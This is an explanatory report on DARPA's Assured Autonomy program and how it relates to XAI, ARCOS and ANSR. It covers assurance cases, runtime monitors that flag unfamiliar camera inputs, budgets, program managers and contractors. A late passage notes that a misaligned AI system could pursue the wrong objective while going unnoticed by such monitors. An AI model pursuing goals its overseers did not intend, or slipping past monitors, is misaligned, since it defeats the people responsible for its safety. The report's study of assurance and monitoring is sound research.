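# DARPA's Assured Autonomy program and its links to XAI, ARCOS and ANSR

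## The four programs and the problem they address

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced the program in August 2017. Its researchers looked for ways to show that cars, aircraft, ships and similar machines stay safe when part of their software has learned its behavior from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Three other DARPA programs dealt with neighboring problems: Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) and Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). All four concern assurance, which means justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is safe and does what it should. Any closer relationship between them is less obvious and depends partly on how DARPA works.

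### How DARPA runs a program

The US government set up DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. The agency has no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, about 100 program managers oversee roughly $3 billion a year and spend it mainly through contracts with companies, universities, nonprofit organizations and federal laboratories.

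A DARPA program usually begins as one manager's idea. DARPA publishes a broad agency announcement, which describes the program and invites proposals. The manager has the main say in choosing the performers, DARPA's term for the organizations it pays to do the research. The work runs in phases, and continued funding depends on progress toward milestones that managers set in advance. DARPA generally funds an idea for three to five years, long enough to find out whether it is feasible, but a manager can stop it sooner.

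The managers are temporary too, with most staying three to five years and about a quarter leaving in any one year. DARPA regards this as a strength, but the Congressional Research Service also recorded two complaints. Some critics think the turnover erodes the agency's institutional memory and leads to duplicated work. Others point out that current and former managers find the new ones, so DARPA may keep drawing on the same network of researchers. Both complaints matter here because two managers could fund similar work without knowing it, and ideas could pass from one program to the next through people without being recorded in any document.

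### Four programs in six years

XAI, the first of the four programs, aimed to create machine-learning techniques that let users understand an AI system, trust it to the right degree and manage it effectively. DARPA published the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on August 10, 2016, and the research ran from May 2017 to 2021.

DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy on August 16, 2017. The day before, its program manager had presented prospective bidders with a plan for three phases between 2018 and 2022 (Neema, 2017, *Assured Autonomy*). The program aimed to create technology for the continual assurance of cyber-physical systems that contain learning-enabled components. A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls physical processes, such as an aircraft or a car. A learning-enabled component is a part whose behavior comes from training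 on data, such as a neural network for vision. Continual assurance means that engineers make a provisional argument for the system's safety at the design stage, then keep checking and updating that argument while the system operates.

ARCOS dates from May 3, 2019, when DARPA issued the notice *Expediting Software Certification for Military Systems, Platforms*. The program aimed to automate the evaluation of evidence about software so that officials could quickly decide whether a system's risk is acceptable for use, a decision called certification. DARPA planned to try the tools on a single software module, then on a set of interacting modules and finally on a realistic military system.

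ANSR is the newest of the four programs. DARPA announced it on June 3, 2022 (DARPA, 2022), and named the research teams in September 2023. It aims to make autonomous systems robust and analyzable enough to deserve trust by developing AI that combines learning from data with explicit reasoning. Its three phases progress from experiments in gaming environments to a live reconnaissance exercise in which the system works without human help.

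With these dates, the programs had plenty of opportunity to borrow from one another. XAI and Assured Autonomy overlapped for about three years, and DARPA opened ARCOS while both were under way. Neema's 48-month schedule for Assured Autonomy would have ended in spring 2022, but DARPA still described the program as ongoing in its June 2022 call for ANSR proposals.

All four programs also began in the Information Innovation Office (I2O), one of DARPA's six technical offices. In May 2026, DARPA renamed it the Information Processing Techniques Office (DARPA, 2026), a name that goes back to the 1960s (DefenseScoop, *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices*). Documents from the programs use the earlier name or its abbreviation. Sharing an office is weak evidence that the programs are closely related, however, because this one has handled work ranging from cybersecurity to data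 analysis.

### Why learning breaks the usual safety argument

Engineers commonly argue for a machine's safety with an assurance case, a structured argument that links safety claims to the evidence for them. Neema illustrated the method and its limits with car brakes.

In manual brake-by-wire, the pedal sends an electrical signal to the brakes. The main claim might be that the car slows as it should whenever the driver presses the pedal. Engineers can split this into smaller claims, such as that the sensor reads the pedal correctly, the controller computes the right force, and the brakes apply that force in time. They then support each claim with tests, simulations or formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a stated property. Neema argued that for a system like this, only the accuracy of the models and the coverage of the tests limit the validity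 of the case. The design is fixed, the inputs are few, and engineers can fully specify what the system should do.

Neema also considered a car that brakes by itself to avoid collisions. It has a camera, a trained neural network that interprets the images, and a controller that learns how the car responds. Neema concluded that engineers can provide safety assurance for the manual brake but can "NOT" do so for the automated one.

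Much of the difficulty is in specifying what the network should recognize. Nobody can describe, pixel by pixel, everything that counts as a pedestrian or a stopped truck, so training images have to serve as the description, and they are always incomplete. An engineer may well be able to prove that the controller brakes whenever the network reports an obstacle closer than some distance. It is much harder to prove that the network reports the right distance on every street and in all weather, because there is no complete specification of correct output to check it against.

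Testing does not fill the gap, because a test measures the error rate only on the inputs it includes. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes an emergency braking system whose network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images. Rain unlike any in the training data can cause a large error in that estimate, which can lead to a collision. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution. A network may pass every test at the design stage and still have a much higher error rate on the road.

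DARPA put more weight on another problem, which is that existing methods assume a system stops learning once it is in use. The program's web page, *Assured Autonomy*, gives this as a reason for the research. It is a real difficulty for Neema's adaptive controller, but it is easy to overstate, because the rain would still be unfamiliar even if engineers froze all the learned parts on the day of delivery.

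Some developers of self-driving cars favored something like test-driving the automated system until the statistics showed that it had no more accidents than human drivers do. Neema cited a 2016 estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that conventional testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the driving, but DARPA thought that it gave very little confidence about rare and severe events, which matter most for a brake. Retraining adds to the problem, because miles driven with the old network are weaker evidence about the new one.

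Neema's "can NOT" described practice in 2017 and did not prove impossibility. By April 2022, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues had published a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency brake in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. This began to fill the gap Neema had identified, although writing a safety case does not guarantee that an authority will accept it.

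### One brake, four questions

Neema used the brake example to explain only Assured Autonomy. Applying it to the other three programs is this report's illustration, not DARPA's own account of them.

Suppose an automated car brakes hard on an empty road. An XAI researcher would start with the driver, who wants to know why. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the program manager's presentation to bidders (Gunning, 2016), lists "Why did you do that?" among users' questions. An explanation might mark the part of the image that most influenced the decision, such as a shadow across the lane. The driver could then learn when to rely on the automated braking and when to be wary. This is useful, but it falls far short of an assurance case, because explaining one stop does not establish how often the braking will fail.

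ARCOS is for the official who must approve the brake's software and who currently has to read through piles of documents to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. ARCOS researchers set out to build tools that generate the evidence, record where each piece came from, assemble the assurance case automatically and estimate how much confidence it deserves. They also wanted one evaluation to serve several systems, because a controller that has passed in one vehicle must currently be evaluated again in the next. DARPA's *ARCOS*, the program's web page, describes military software in general and does not mention machine learning. The official would therefore have the same question about the manual brake, and a faster evaluation would not supply the missing evidence about the vision network.

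Assured Autonomy addresses whether the car stays safe in conditions that its training did not cover. Neema's approach was to accept conditional evidence. For example, engineers might show that the distance estimate is accurate as long as the camera images resemble the training images. A runtime monitor then checks that condition on the road. A runtime monitor is software that watches a system in operation and signals or acts when conditions leave the range for which engineers argued safety. Its findings feed a dynamic assurance case, which the system re-evaluates as new evidence comes in.

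Cai and Koutsoukos, whose work DARPA partly funded, designed such a monitor for their emergency brake, and its logic is simple enough to follow. They set aside some familiar images for calibration and gave each a score for how strange it looks next to the rest of the training data. Each new camera image gets a score in the same way. The monitor then computes

p = (calibration images at least as strange as the new one) ÷ (all calibration images).

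If only 4 of 1,000 calibration images are as strange as the new one, p is 0.004. With an alarm threshold of 0.01, the monitor would flag the image. The threshold also limits false alarms. If the road images come from the same distribution as the training images, the monitor should flag no more than about 1% of them. That is still too many for a camera that takes many pictures a second, so Cai and Koutsoukos combined the p-values from a run of images into a score that grows only when many of the p-values are small.

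Such a monitor detects strange images, which are not always the ones the network gets wrong. After an alarm, a different controller or a human has to take over. The monitor also needs computing power, and a car has little to spare. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, pointed out that giving a detector more time to respond can make it more accurate but hurt the performance of the network it protects.

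ANSR addresses the problems that remain even when these methods work. DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), acknowledged that engineers had become better at finding defects in learned components. However, they could repair a defect only by retraining the network, with no guarantee that the defect would go away. Another problem is that a machine that keeps falling back on its safe mode does not complete its mission. For example, a car that hands control to the driver in every rain shower may be safe, but few people would want it.

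To let engineers find and repair faults in perception systems like the brake's, DARPA proposed neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic, programs or equations. In the car, the network might report a truck 40 meters ahead, while written rules check the report against what trucks can do. For example, a truck cannot vanish between two images or jump 20 meters sideways. If a rule is wrong, an engineer can read and change it.

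In its 2016 XAI call, DARPA said that early AI systems reasoned with readable symbols and could list their steps, but were too brittle for the real world. In 2022, it hypothesized that combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning would keep the strengths of both. A later DARPA program called CLARA again combines machine learning with automated reasoning, because machine learning alone is still hard to explain and verify, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

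### What would count as a link

Three kinds of evidence could show that the four programs are related: an explicit acknowledgment that one drew on another, shared people or funding, and reused tools or methods. Similar questions are weaker evidence, because anyone worried about learned software in those years would have asked some of them.

In its call for ANSR proposals, DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with several results, including verification tools, monitors and a framework for assurance cases. This is direct evidence of a link between the two programs, although DARPA was describing its own success.

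Programs that shared people or money could also have shared ideas, but the overlap doesn't prove that they did. For instance, Neema introduced both Assured Autonomy and ANSR. In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, published short profiles of DARPA programs. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) and DOT&E's *ARCOS* (2022) both list William Martin as project lead.

Reused tools or methods are the strongest evidence of a link between programs, because they show that one program's work was useful to another. They are also the hardest to trace. DARPA wanted Assured Autonomy's tools to be publicly available and XAI's software to go into a shared toolkit, which makes tracing easier because researchers elsewhere could use them and name them in their papers and code.

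## What the programs' own documents asked for

Two months before DARPA published its XAI call, the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, concluded that the military should adopt autonomous systems faster and that success would depend on trust. Designers would have to make each system trustworthy for its intended missions, and people would have to be able to tell during use whether it was still working reliably and within its limits. The board warned that if a machine keeps learning after delivery, the checks its makers ran beforehand will no longer be enough.

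DARPA built Assured Autonomy around the same two requirements. Its 2017 announcement repeats the board's phrase "inevitable variations in operational trustworthiness", and DARPA proposed to measure and address these variations during operation. Neema quoted another passage from the board's report to Assured Autonomy bidders, and DARPA cited it again at the start of the 2022 ANSR call.

The board also said that operators, commanders, designers, testers, policymakers, lawmakers and the public need grounds for trust. The DARPA programs differ most clearly in which of these groups they set out to convince.

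### Proofs about ordinary software

DARPA said in 2017 that Assured Autonomy built on recent breakthroughs in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for writing software and proving that it behaves as specified. DARPA had tested these techniques in an earlier program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS).

*HACMS*, DARPA's case study of the program of that name, describes how researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code in a hobby quadcopter. They also divided the software on its mission computer into partitions, so that an attacker who broke into one could not reach the rest. They then did the same for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. A team of friendly hackers had taken over the helicopter's flight-control computer before the change, but afterwards they tried for six weeks and failed. DARPA then gave them access to the partition that ran the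 camera, and they still could not get out of it, even while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board.

Some of this work continued in CASE, a later DARPA project that one HACMS team joined, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. In the ANSR call, DARPA cited a drone-hacking event at the DEF CON security convention to show that engineers can analyze and harden traditional software. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* identifies the drone's software as HACMS work. Ray Richards, the manager who introduced ARCOS, told the magazine that nobody at the event managed to break in.

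HACMS applied proofs to code whose correct behavior engineers could write down. Such a proof can show that the camera software cannot leave its partition, but not that a neural network will recognize a truck in the camera's images. With Assured Autonomy, DARPA tried to extend this kind of rigor to the neural network.

### Assured Autonomy's four areas and its targets

Neema divided the work into four technical areas and illustrated them with a robotic ship that follows another vessel without hitting anything.

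Teams in *design for assurance* would build tools to verify a learning system before the ship sails. They might prove, for instance, that the ship obeys international collision-avoidance rules as long as it classifies the other vessel correctly. They would also develop simulations that provoke unexpected behavior, and ways to generate runtime monitors automatically from the design.

*Assurance monitoring and control* covered the ship in operation. Monitors would enforce hard safety limits and detect when conditions at sea had drifted from those in the training data. This area also included algorithms that stay within safety constraints while they learn.

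*Dynamic assurance* combined the two kinds of evidence. Its teams would write assurance cases precisely enough for a computer to evaluate, so that a warning from a monitor could lower confidence in every claim that depended on it.

Teams in *integration and experimentation* would supply the vehicles and test problems. Neema barred them from the other three areas, which kept them from testing their own tools. Neema also wanted two different platforms, to show that the methods were not limited to one kind of machine.

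The tasks would get harder in each phase. The ship would first learn to recognize objects, then learn the tactics of a vessel trying to escape, and finally learn how both vessels move. Neema planned simulations for the first two phases and a physical demonstration for the third, with these illustrative targets:

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that tools can verify | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
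| Monitoring overhead | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the dynamic assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 of baseline | 0.01 of baseline | 0.001 of baseline |

The dimensions are the quantities that describe the system's state, such as position, speed and heading. If each could take only ten values, 20 dimensions would give 10²⁰ possible states and 100 dimensions would give 10¹⁰⁰. No computer can check that many one at a time, so the tools would have to check whole regions of states at once. Monitoring overhead is the share of the machine's normal computing resources that the monitors use.

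The target for trials is the most ambitious. At 0.001 of the baseline, 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials would become 10 to 100. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 100,000 clean trials that limit is 0.003%. After 100 it is 3%, which is far too high for a brake, and after 10 it is about 26%. The target therefore makes sense only if proofs, simulations and monitors provide almost all the confidence that used to come from physical testing.

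Neema told bidders to propose their own measures, so it would be unfair to grade the program strictly against this table. All four measures in the table concern the assurance tools, and none tracks how often the machine completes its mission. That omission became important when DARPA wrote the ANSR call.

### The user and the certifier

Assured Autonomy's tools were for engineers, who would build them into the design process. Gunning, by contrast, defined XAI's target as an end user who depends on a system's decisions and needs to understand the reasons for them. Examples were an analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue and an operator deciding which missions to delegate to a drone.

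The aim was for such people to trust the system *appropriately*, which includes distrusting it where it is weak. Gunning split the research into three strands. The first was explainable models. Teams could modify a neural network so that its internal features match things people recognize, choose a more structured kind of model from the start, or probe a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. The second was the interface that presents the explanation. The third was the psychology of explanation, where one team would summarize existing theories and turn them into a computational model that predicts which explanations work.

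An explainable AI program has to test people as well as software. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* describes experiments in which users do a task with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and with a conventional system for comparison. The evaluators measure whether users like the explanations, can predict what the system will do, and make better decisions. The last two measures matter because a clear and satisfying explanation can still leave someone with a false idea of how the system works. Even a perfect score would show only that users know the system's weaknesses, not that those weaknesses have been fixed.

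Gunning hoped explanations might help users correct a system's mistakes, but listed this as "extra credit". In ANSR, repairing faults became a central concern.

ARCOS was meant to help the people who certify software. DARPA said that human evaluators face more evidence than they can absorb, bring different expertise and biases to it, and often have to guess what a vague requirement means. Different evaluators could therefore reach different verdicts on the same software. DARPA wanted tools to generate, curate and assess evidence, and required them to work on both old and new software.

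Reuse was the harder problem. Richards said in DARPA's 2019 announcement that certifying a subsystem for one platform does not certify it for all of them. Suppose engineers have shown that a brake controller responds in time, provided that a speed reading arrives every 10 milliseconds. In a truck with a slower sensor, their evidence may not apply, even though the controller's code is identical. DARPA wanted to evaluate components separately and then combine the results, which works only if somebody records the assumptions behind each result and checks them again in the new system.

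This is very close to Neema's conditional evidence, because in both programs a result holds only under stated assumptions. ARCOS's tools would check those assumptions when engineers assemble a system, and Assured Autonomy's monitors would check them while it runs. DARPA also wanted both programs to produce machine-readable assurance cases, ways to build them automatically and estimates of confidence in them. However, DARPA did not mention Assured Autonomy in its ARCOS announcement or on the ARCOS web page. The documents do not show whether the two managers influenced each other or both drew on the same research into assurance cases.

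### What ANSR kept from Assured Autonomy

DARPA was much more explicit in its 2022 ANSR call. It credited Assured Autonomy with verification tools, monitors, an assurance case framework and recovery strategies that avoid the worst outcomes. It then named two defects that these advances had not removed.

The first is that engineers can repair a network only by retraining it. If a network overlooks trucks in fog, they can add foggy images and retrain it, but training adjusts a huge number of internal settings together, and nobody can identify the one that was wrong. The retrained network may also be worse at something else.

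The second defect is that a system can stay safe by giving up too often. If a drone's monitor has a 1% chance of triggering the fallback in any minute, and the minutes are independent, the chance of getting through a one-hour mission without a fallback is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Nearly half the missions would end early, but the drone could still have a perfect safety record. Assured Autonomy's illustrative targets would not have revealed this problem because they did not count completed missions.

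In DARPA's view, both defects came from the way networks learn. A network fits patterns in its training data without knowing what produced them, and it cannot easily use what people already know about physics or the situation. Better monitors would not change that, so DARPA proposed to change the training:

1. The network adjusts its internal settings to fit the data, as usual.
2. A second procedure searches for a combination of readable parts, such as equations or short programs, that reproduces the same data.
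3. The training software combines the two representations and measures again how well they fit.
4. The cycle repeats until the readable part stops changing.

For a truck on a road, the readable part might be an equation of motion. In use, the finished system would search for an answer that fits both the equation and the network's output for the image. An engineer could inspect the equation, correct it and prove things about it, which addresses the repair problem. If the equation also holds in places the training data did not cover, the monitor should trigger the fallback less often.

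These were hypotheses, and DARPA described the training method as only one possible approach. It based its confidence on a few early results. Anderson and colleagues (2020) had trained a system to write control policies as small, verifiable programs, and these policies avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. Gothoskar and colleagues (2021) had used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of how objects were positioned. In several cases, accuracy was 30–40% above the baseline.

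DARPA also included evidence on the other side. Cyc, a decades-long effort to write down common-sense knowledge, had accumulated tens of millions of rules and was still inadequate for many real tasks. A hybrid system will have the same trouble wherever its rules are incomplete. DARPA was betting that learning could supply much of the knowledge people had failed to write by hand.

ANSR's technical areas reflect this change of approach. The first, *Algorithms and architectures*, covers new hybrid methods and has no real counterpart in Assured Autonomy, where safer learning was only part of the work on monitoring. *Specification and assurance* covers most of the work that Assured Autonomy had divided among three areas, and DARPA suggested dynamic assurance cases as one possible method. Teams in this area would map the situations in which they can guarantee the system's behavior, try to cover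 as much of the expected mission as possible, and estimate the risk outside those situations. *Platforms and capability demonstration* resembles the earlier program's test area. *Assurance assays and evaluation* assigns a separate team to attack the other teams' safety claims.

The test mission was also harder than following a ship. A drone would explore a crowded city and work out who was friendly, hostile or neutral, with a person choosing only the area to search. DARPA wanted the drone to carry an "effects payload", a term that can include weapons, with a human supervising its use.

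DARPA set a target of a tenfold improvement over current baselines. For accuracy, a natural reading is one-tenth as many errors, because DARPA put existing object recognition at about 60% with a moderate amount of training data, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. That would raise accuracy from 60% to 96%. The other main target, for robustness, was that performance should fall by less than 5% when evaluators changed the scene, for example by altering which vehicles appear and how they move.

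The technical sections of the call don't mention XAI or ARCOS. DARPA complained that machine learning lacks transparency and interpretability, and said it would consider transparency when judging trustworthiness. The complaint resembles XAI's, but many researchers shared it by 2022. The call therefore shows that ANSR drew on Assured Autonomy, but not whether it also drew on XAI or ARCOS.

### Was scaling up unsustainable?

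DARPA also justified ANSR with an argument that looks weaker now than it did then. The call says that industry's practice of building ever larger networks was "not sustainable", because they need so much computing and data and adding more brings diminishing returns. DARPA's news release repeated the point about computing and data.

Industry has since sustained it for more than four years, and the leading models have kept improving, partly because of better training methods. Read as a forecast, DARPA's claim was badly wrong.

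DARPA's objection about trust does not depend on cost. In the call, DARPA says that military systems must work in unfamiliar places and be auditable by people. A larger network may make fewer errors on average, but an engineer may still be unable to show where the remaining errors will occur.

DARPA's point about military conditions also does not depend on how the large AI companies fare. It described defense applications as short of both data and computing, with limited access to the cloud. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a remote data center, and it can carry only limited hardware and battery. The military also cannot easily collect thousands of images of an enemy vehicle that it has seen only twice. Models trained on huge public collections may need fewer military examples than DARPA expected in 2022, which would ease the data problem, but they would still have to run on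 the drone's limited hardware.

### The office's priorities in 2026

The office behind all four programs, by then renamed, still raised the concern about computing when it published a general call for research in June 2026. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) asks for "vastly more energy-efficient and assured" AI that works at the edge of the network, meaning on equipment in the field. It also asks for AI that soldiers can understand, which recalls XAI's original aim. Its description of the office's research aims does not name any of the four programs.

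DARPA added a goal it had not set for Assured Autonomy or ANSR, which was to reduce the risk of misalignment between what machines do and what people want. This problem differs from the failures that worried Neema in 2017, such as a car misreading the road and braking for a shadow. A misaligned system could read the road perfectly and still pursue the wrong objective, and a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would not detect that.

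DARPA named formal methods as its preferred approach to resilient software in general, and said that their judicious use can eliminate nearly all exploitable vulnerabilities. HACMS gives that claim some support for conventional code. Applying the same methods to a learned component still requires someone to specify what the component should do, the problem Assured Autonomy started with.

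## What budgets, awards and staffing show

Programs can be closer than their documents suggest if the same people manage them or the same laboratories do the research.

### The money

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), part of its fiscal 2020 budget request to Congress, lists XAI and Assured Autonomy one after the other in a project titled Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis.

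| Budget, $ million | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | 17.4 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| Assured Autonomy | 15.7 | 17.5 | 25.6 |
| Whole project | 69.2 | 96.9 | 161.2 |

Funding for the two programs grew at nearly the same rate, but the budget project they shared is only an accounting category. It also covered machine translation of languages that few linguists know and software that compares conflicting accounts of events. The project grew faster than either program, so their combined share of its money fell from 48% in 2018 to 32% in the 2020 request.

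DARPA sometimes notes in its budget that one program grew out of another. For example, it wrote that RACE, an anonymous messaging program, built on technologies from the earlier SafeWare program. The entries for XAI and Assured Autonomy contain no such note about each other. This is only slight evidence against a link, because RACE was new, while XAI and Assured Autonomy were already under way.

ANSR's money seems to have come from the same project. HigherGov, a website that compiles federal spending records, summarizes the fiscal 2026 budget in *Information & Communications Technology*. It lists "hybrid neuro-symbolic AI for trustworthy autonomy", almost certainly ANSR, among the project's work. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), by the defense analyst Vincent Carchidi, puts ANSR's budget at $9.6 million for fiscal 2023, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for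 2025 and $4 million for 2026. Carchidi attributes the 2026 drop to DARPA moving ANSR into a new budget project and, probably, to the program nearing its end. The new project has nearly the same name as the old one.

Carchidi also reads ANSR as a sign that DARPA does not share industry's confidence in purely neural systems. That fits the ANSR call, but the program's funding makes it hard to see ANSR as the Pentagon's main investment in AI. ANSR totals $46.6 million over four years, while in the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The comparison is rough, because early research costs less than prototypes and the contract figures are ceilings, not actual spending.

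ARCOS is harder to place. For fiscal 2020, DARPA requested $24.1 million for a new program, Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, whose applications included "automated approaches for accreditation of military software systems". DARPA opened ARCOS two months after the request with much the same aim, so some of this money may have been meant for it. However, the budget entry does not name ARCOS, and the $24.1 million also covered AI-assisted vetting interviews and technology to restore movement to patients with damage to the central nervous system. In slides from November 2022, DARPA listed ARCOS with software security programs, namely CASE, which succeeded some of the HACMS work, and programs on software patches and secure 5G networks.

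ARCOS cost at least $18.1 million, based on two contractors' announcements. GrammaTech (2020), a software-analysis company, announced a four-year contract for $7.6 million, and GE (2022) described a $10.5 million project led by its research arm. According to GE, recertifying software after modest changes can take a year and cost $5 million, which is about half the cost of its ARCOS project.

### The managers

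Sandeep Neema is the clearest link between any of the programs. According to DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema*, he conceived, developed and managed Assured Autonomy, ANSR and a third program, Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems, while at the agency from July 2016 to September 2022.

DARPA opened Symbiotic Design in August 2019 as part of AI Next, a $2 billion campaign of AI research. At the time, Neema complained that engineers still designed cyber-physical systems largely by hand and sometimes took decades, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. DOT&E's *SDCPS* (2023) describes the program's goal as AI that helps engineers produce "correct-by-construction" designs within months. Each step in such a design preserves the required properties, so engineers should not have to hunt for violations at the end. Symbiotic Design dealt with the same kinds of machines as Assured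 Autonomy, but it used AI to design them instead of focusing on the AI inside them.

MeriTalk reported that Neema was also ANSR's program manager when DARPA announced it in June 2022. The ANSR call's praise for Assured Autonomy, his earlier program, is therefore not independent. Its criticisms are more credible because, although he wanted to justify a new program, he had little else to gain from pointing out the defects the earlier one had left. Later researchers could also check both complaints.

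By then Neema had apparently handed over Assured Autonomy to William Martin. DOT&E's profiles of Assured Autonomy and ARCOS list Martin as the lead of both. He could easily have introduced the two groups of researchers or passed tools between them. But sharing a lead cannot explain why the programs looked alike from the start, because ARCOS was already three years old and Assured Autonomy was older.

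Ray Richards's career better explains the ideas that ARCOS shares with Assured Autonomy. In *Foundational and Translational Research and Development*, Richards (2020) listed HACMS, CASE and ARCOS among the DARPA programs he managed. Before that, he had led formal methods research at an aerospace and defense company for more than a decade, and had done mathematical analyses to support the certification of a microprocessor and an operating system. Someone with that background would not have needed to take the shared ideas from Assured Autonomy. Assured Autonomy also built on formal methods, so the ideas seem more likely to have come from that field than from one program influencing the other, although Neema and Richards worked in the same office and may well have talked.

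Alvaro Velasquez had taken over ANSR by September 2023. In the 2022 announcement, Neema had said that new approaches would help ensure that autonomous systems "operate safely and perform as intended", which would be integral to trust. DARPA's 2023 announcement attributes almost the same sentence to Velasquez. This suggests that the program's aim stayed the same under the new manager, though the press office may simply have reused the wording.

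XAI had its own managers, first David Gunning and later Matt Turek, so any link between it and the other programs is more likely to be through researchers than managers.

### The contractors

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names ten organizations, including the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which tests what the others build. According to HigherGov's *HR001122D0001-HR001123F0015*, APL received its order in April 2023 without competition. The order is worth up to $5.5 million and could run until March 2027. SRI International, a research institute that develops both algorithms and assurance methods for ANSR, puts its funding at $5.4 million in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)*. DARPA was prepared to pay about as much for independent testing as for one of its main research teams.

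SRI's framework, TrinityNS, combines logic programming with foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data. SRI, one of DARPA's teams, was building on these models about a year after DARPA called the growth of such networks unsustainable.

Assured Autonomy was still funding research when ANSR began. HigherGov's *FA875018C0092* describes a contract for research in Malibu, California, on assurance cases. Its potential value rose from $10 million to $12.6 million, and its potential end date moved from May 2022 to September 2024. For a year or more, researchers in the two programs could therefore have compared results as they worked.

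The numbers of this contract and GrammaTech's ARCOS contract both begin with FA8750, the code for an Air Force Research Laboratory office in Rome, New York. The link is only administrative, because the office handles contracts on DARPA's behalf. DARPA also awarded some ARCOS contracts itself, including one to Siege Technologies in November 2020, according to SAM Daily's *Award Notice for Automated Rapid Certification Of Software (ARCOS)* (2021).

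Two organizations worked on both Assured Autonomy and ARCOS. Galois, a company that specializes in proving software correct, describes its Assured Autonomy project in *Assured Learning* and also joined GE's ARCOS team. Cai and Koutsoukos, who designed the emergency brake monitor, worked at Vanderbilt University. Vanderbilt later announced, in *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*, a public website for the tools that ARCOS teams had developed.

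The table gives the main performers. For XAI it includes only those that also worked on another of the four programs.

| Program | Performer | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | UC Berkeley, UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, SRI, Oregon State | Explainable models and interfaces | Gunning and Aha |
| Assured Autonomy | Galois, with Purdue, UT Austin, Oregon State and Rice | Training, testing and monitoring learned controllers | Galois |
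| Assured Autonomy | Vanderbilt | Runtime monitors | Cai and Koutsoukos |
| ARCOS | GE Research, with GE Aviation Systems and Guardtime Federal | Automated assurance model for a complex aircraft system | GE |
| ARCOS | Galois, in GE's team | Measuring confidence in evidence from its origin and handling | GE |
| ARCOS | GrammaTech | Evidence about software available only as machine code | GrammaTech |
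| ARCOS | Vanderbilt | Public tool portal | Vanderbilt University |
| ANSR | SRI, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace | Algorithms and assurance methods | DARPA |
| ANSR | UCLA, Central Florida, Monash, Carnegie Mellon | Algorithms | DARPA |
| ANSR | Systems & Technology Research | Use cases for demonstrations | DARPA |
| ANSR | Johns Hopkins APL | Independent testing | DARPA |

Boeing and Northrop Grumman handled evaluation for Assured Autonomy. In ANSR, DARPA divided that work between Systems & Technology Research, which designs the missions, and APL, which judges the results.

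Four of ANSR's eight algorithm teams come from institutions that had also led XAI research. The strength of that connection depends on how many institutions could have done the work. If DARPA had drawn the eight at random from *N* qualified institutions, including the 11 that led XAI's technical teams, the expected overlap would be 8 × 11 ÷ *N*. That gives four, the actual overlap, if *N* is 22, and about 0.9 if *N* is 100. Nobody knows *N*, and DARPA doesn't choose at random. Berkeley, UCLA and Carnegie Mellon also have so many AI researchers that one university can win two contracts for people who have never worked together.

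Galois also worked on both ARCOS and Assured Autonomy, and both projects concern confidence in evidence, but their technical problems are quite different. David Archer, who led the ARCOS team at Galois, specializes in the origins and handling of data. His task was to quantify how far a certifier should trust a piece of evidence, based on where it came from, who had handled it and when it had changed. In Assured Autonomy, Galois planned to train neural networks in a way that allowed it to prove them correct, to generate tests from a symbolic model of the network, and to monitor the machine in operation.

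Neema became a professor at Vanderbilt in August 2020, two years before he left DARPA. This kind of overlap worries DARPA's critics. However, Vanderbilt already had relevant experience from Assured Autonomy, and DARPA announced the ANSR teams a year after Neema left. The public record doesn't show what part, if any, he played in choosing them. Vanderbilt is a plausible route for ideas, since it had people who knew Assured Autonomy from both the funding and the research side.

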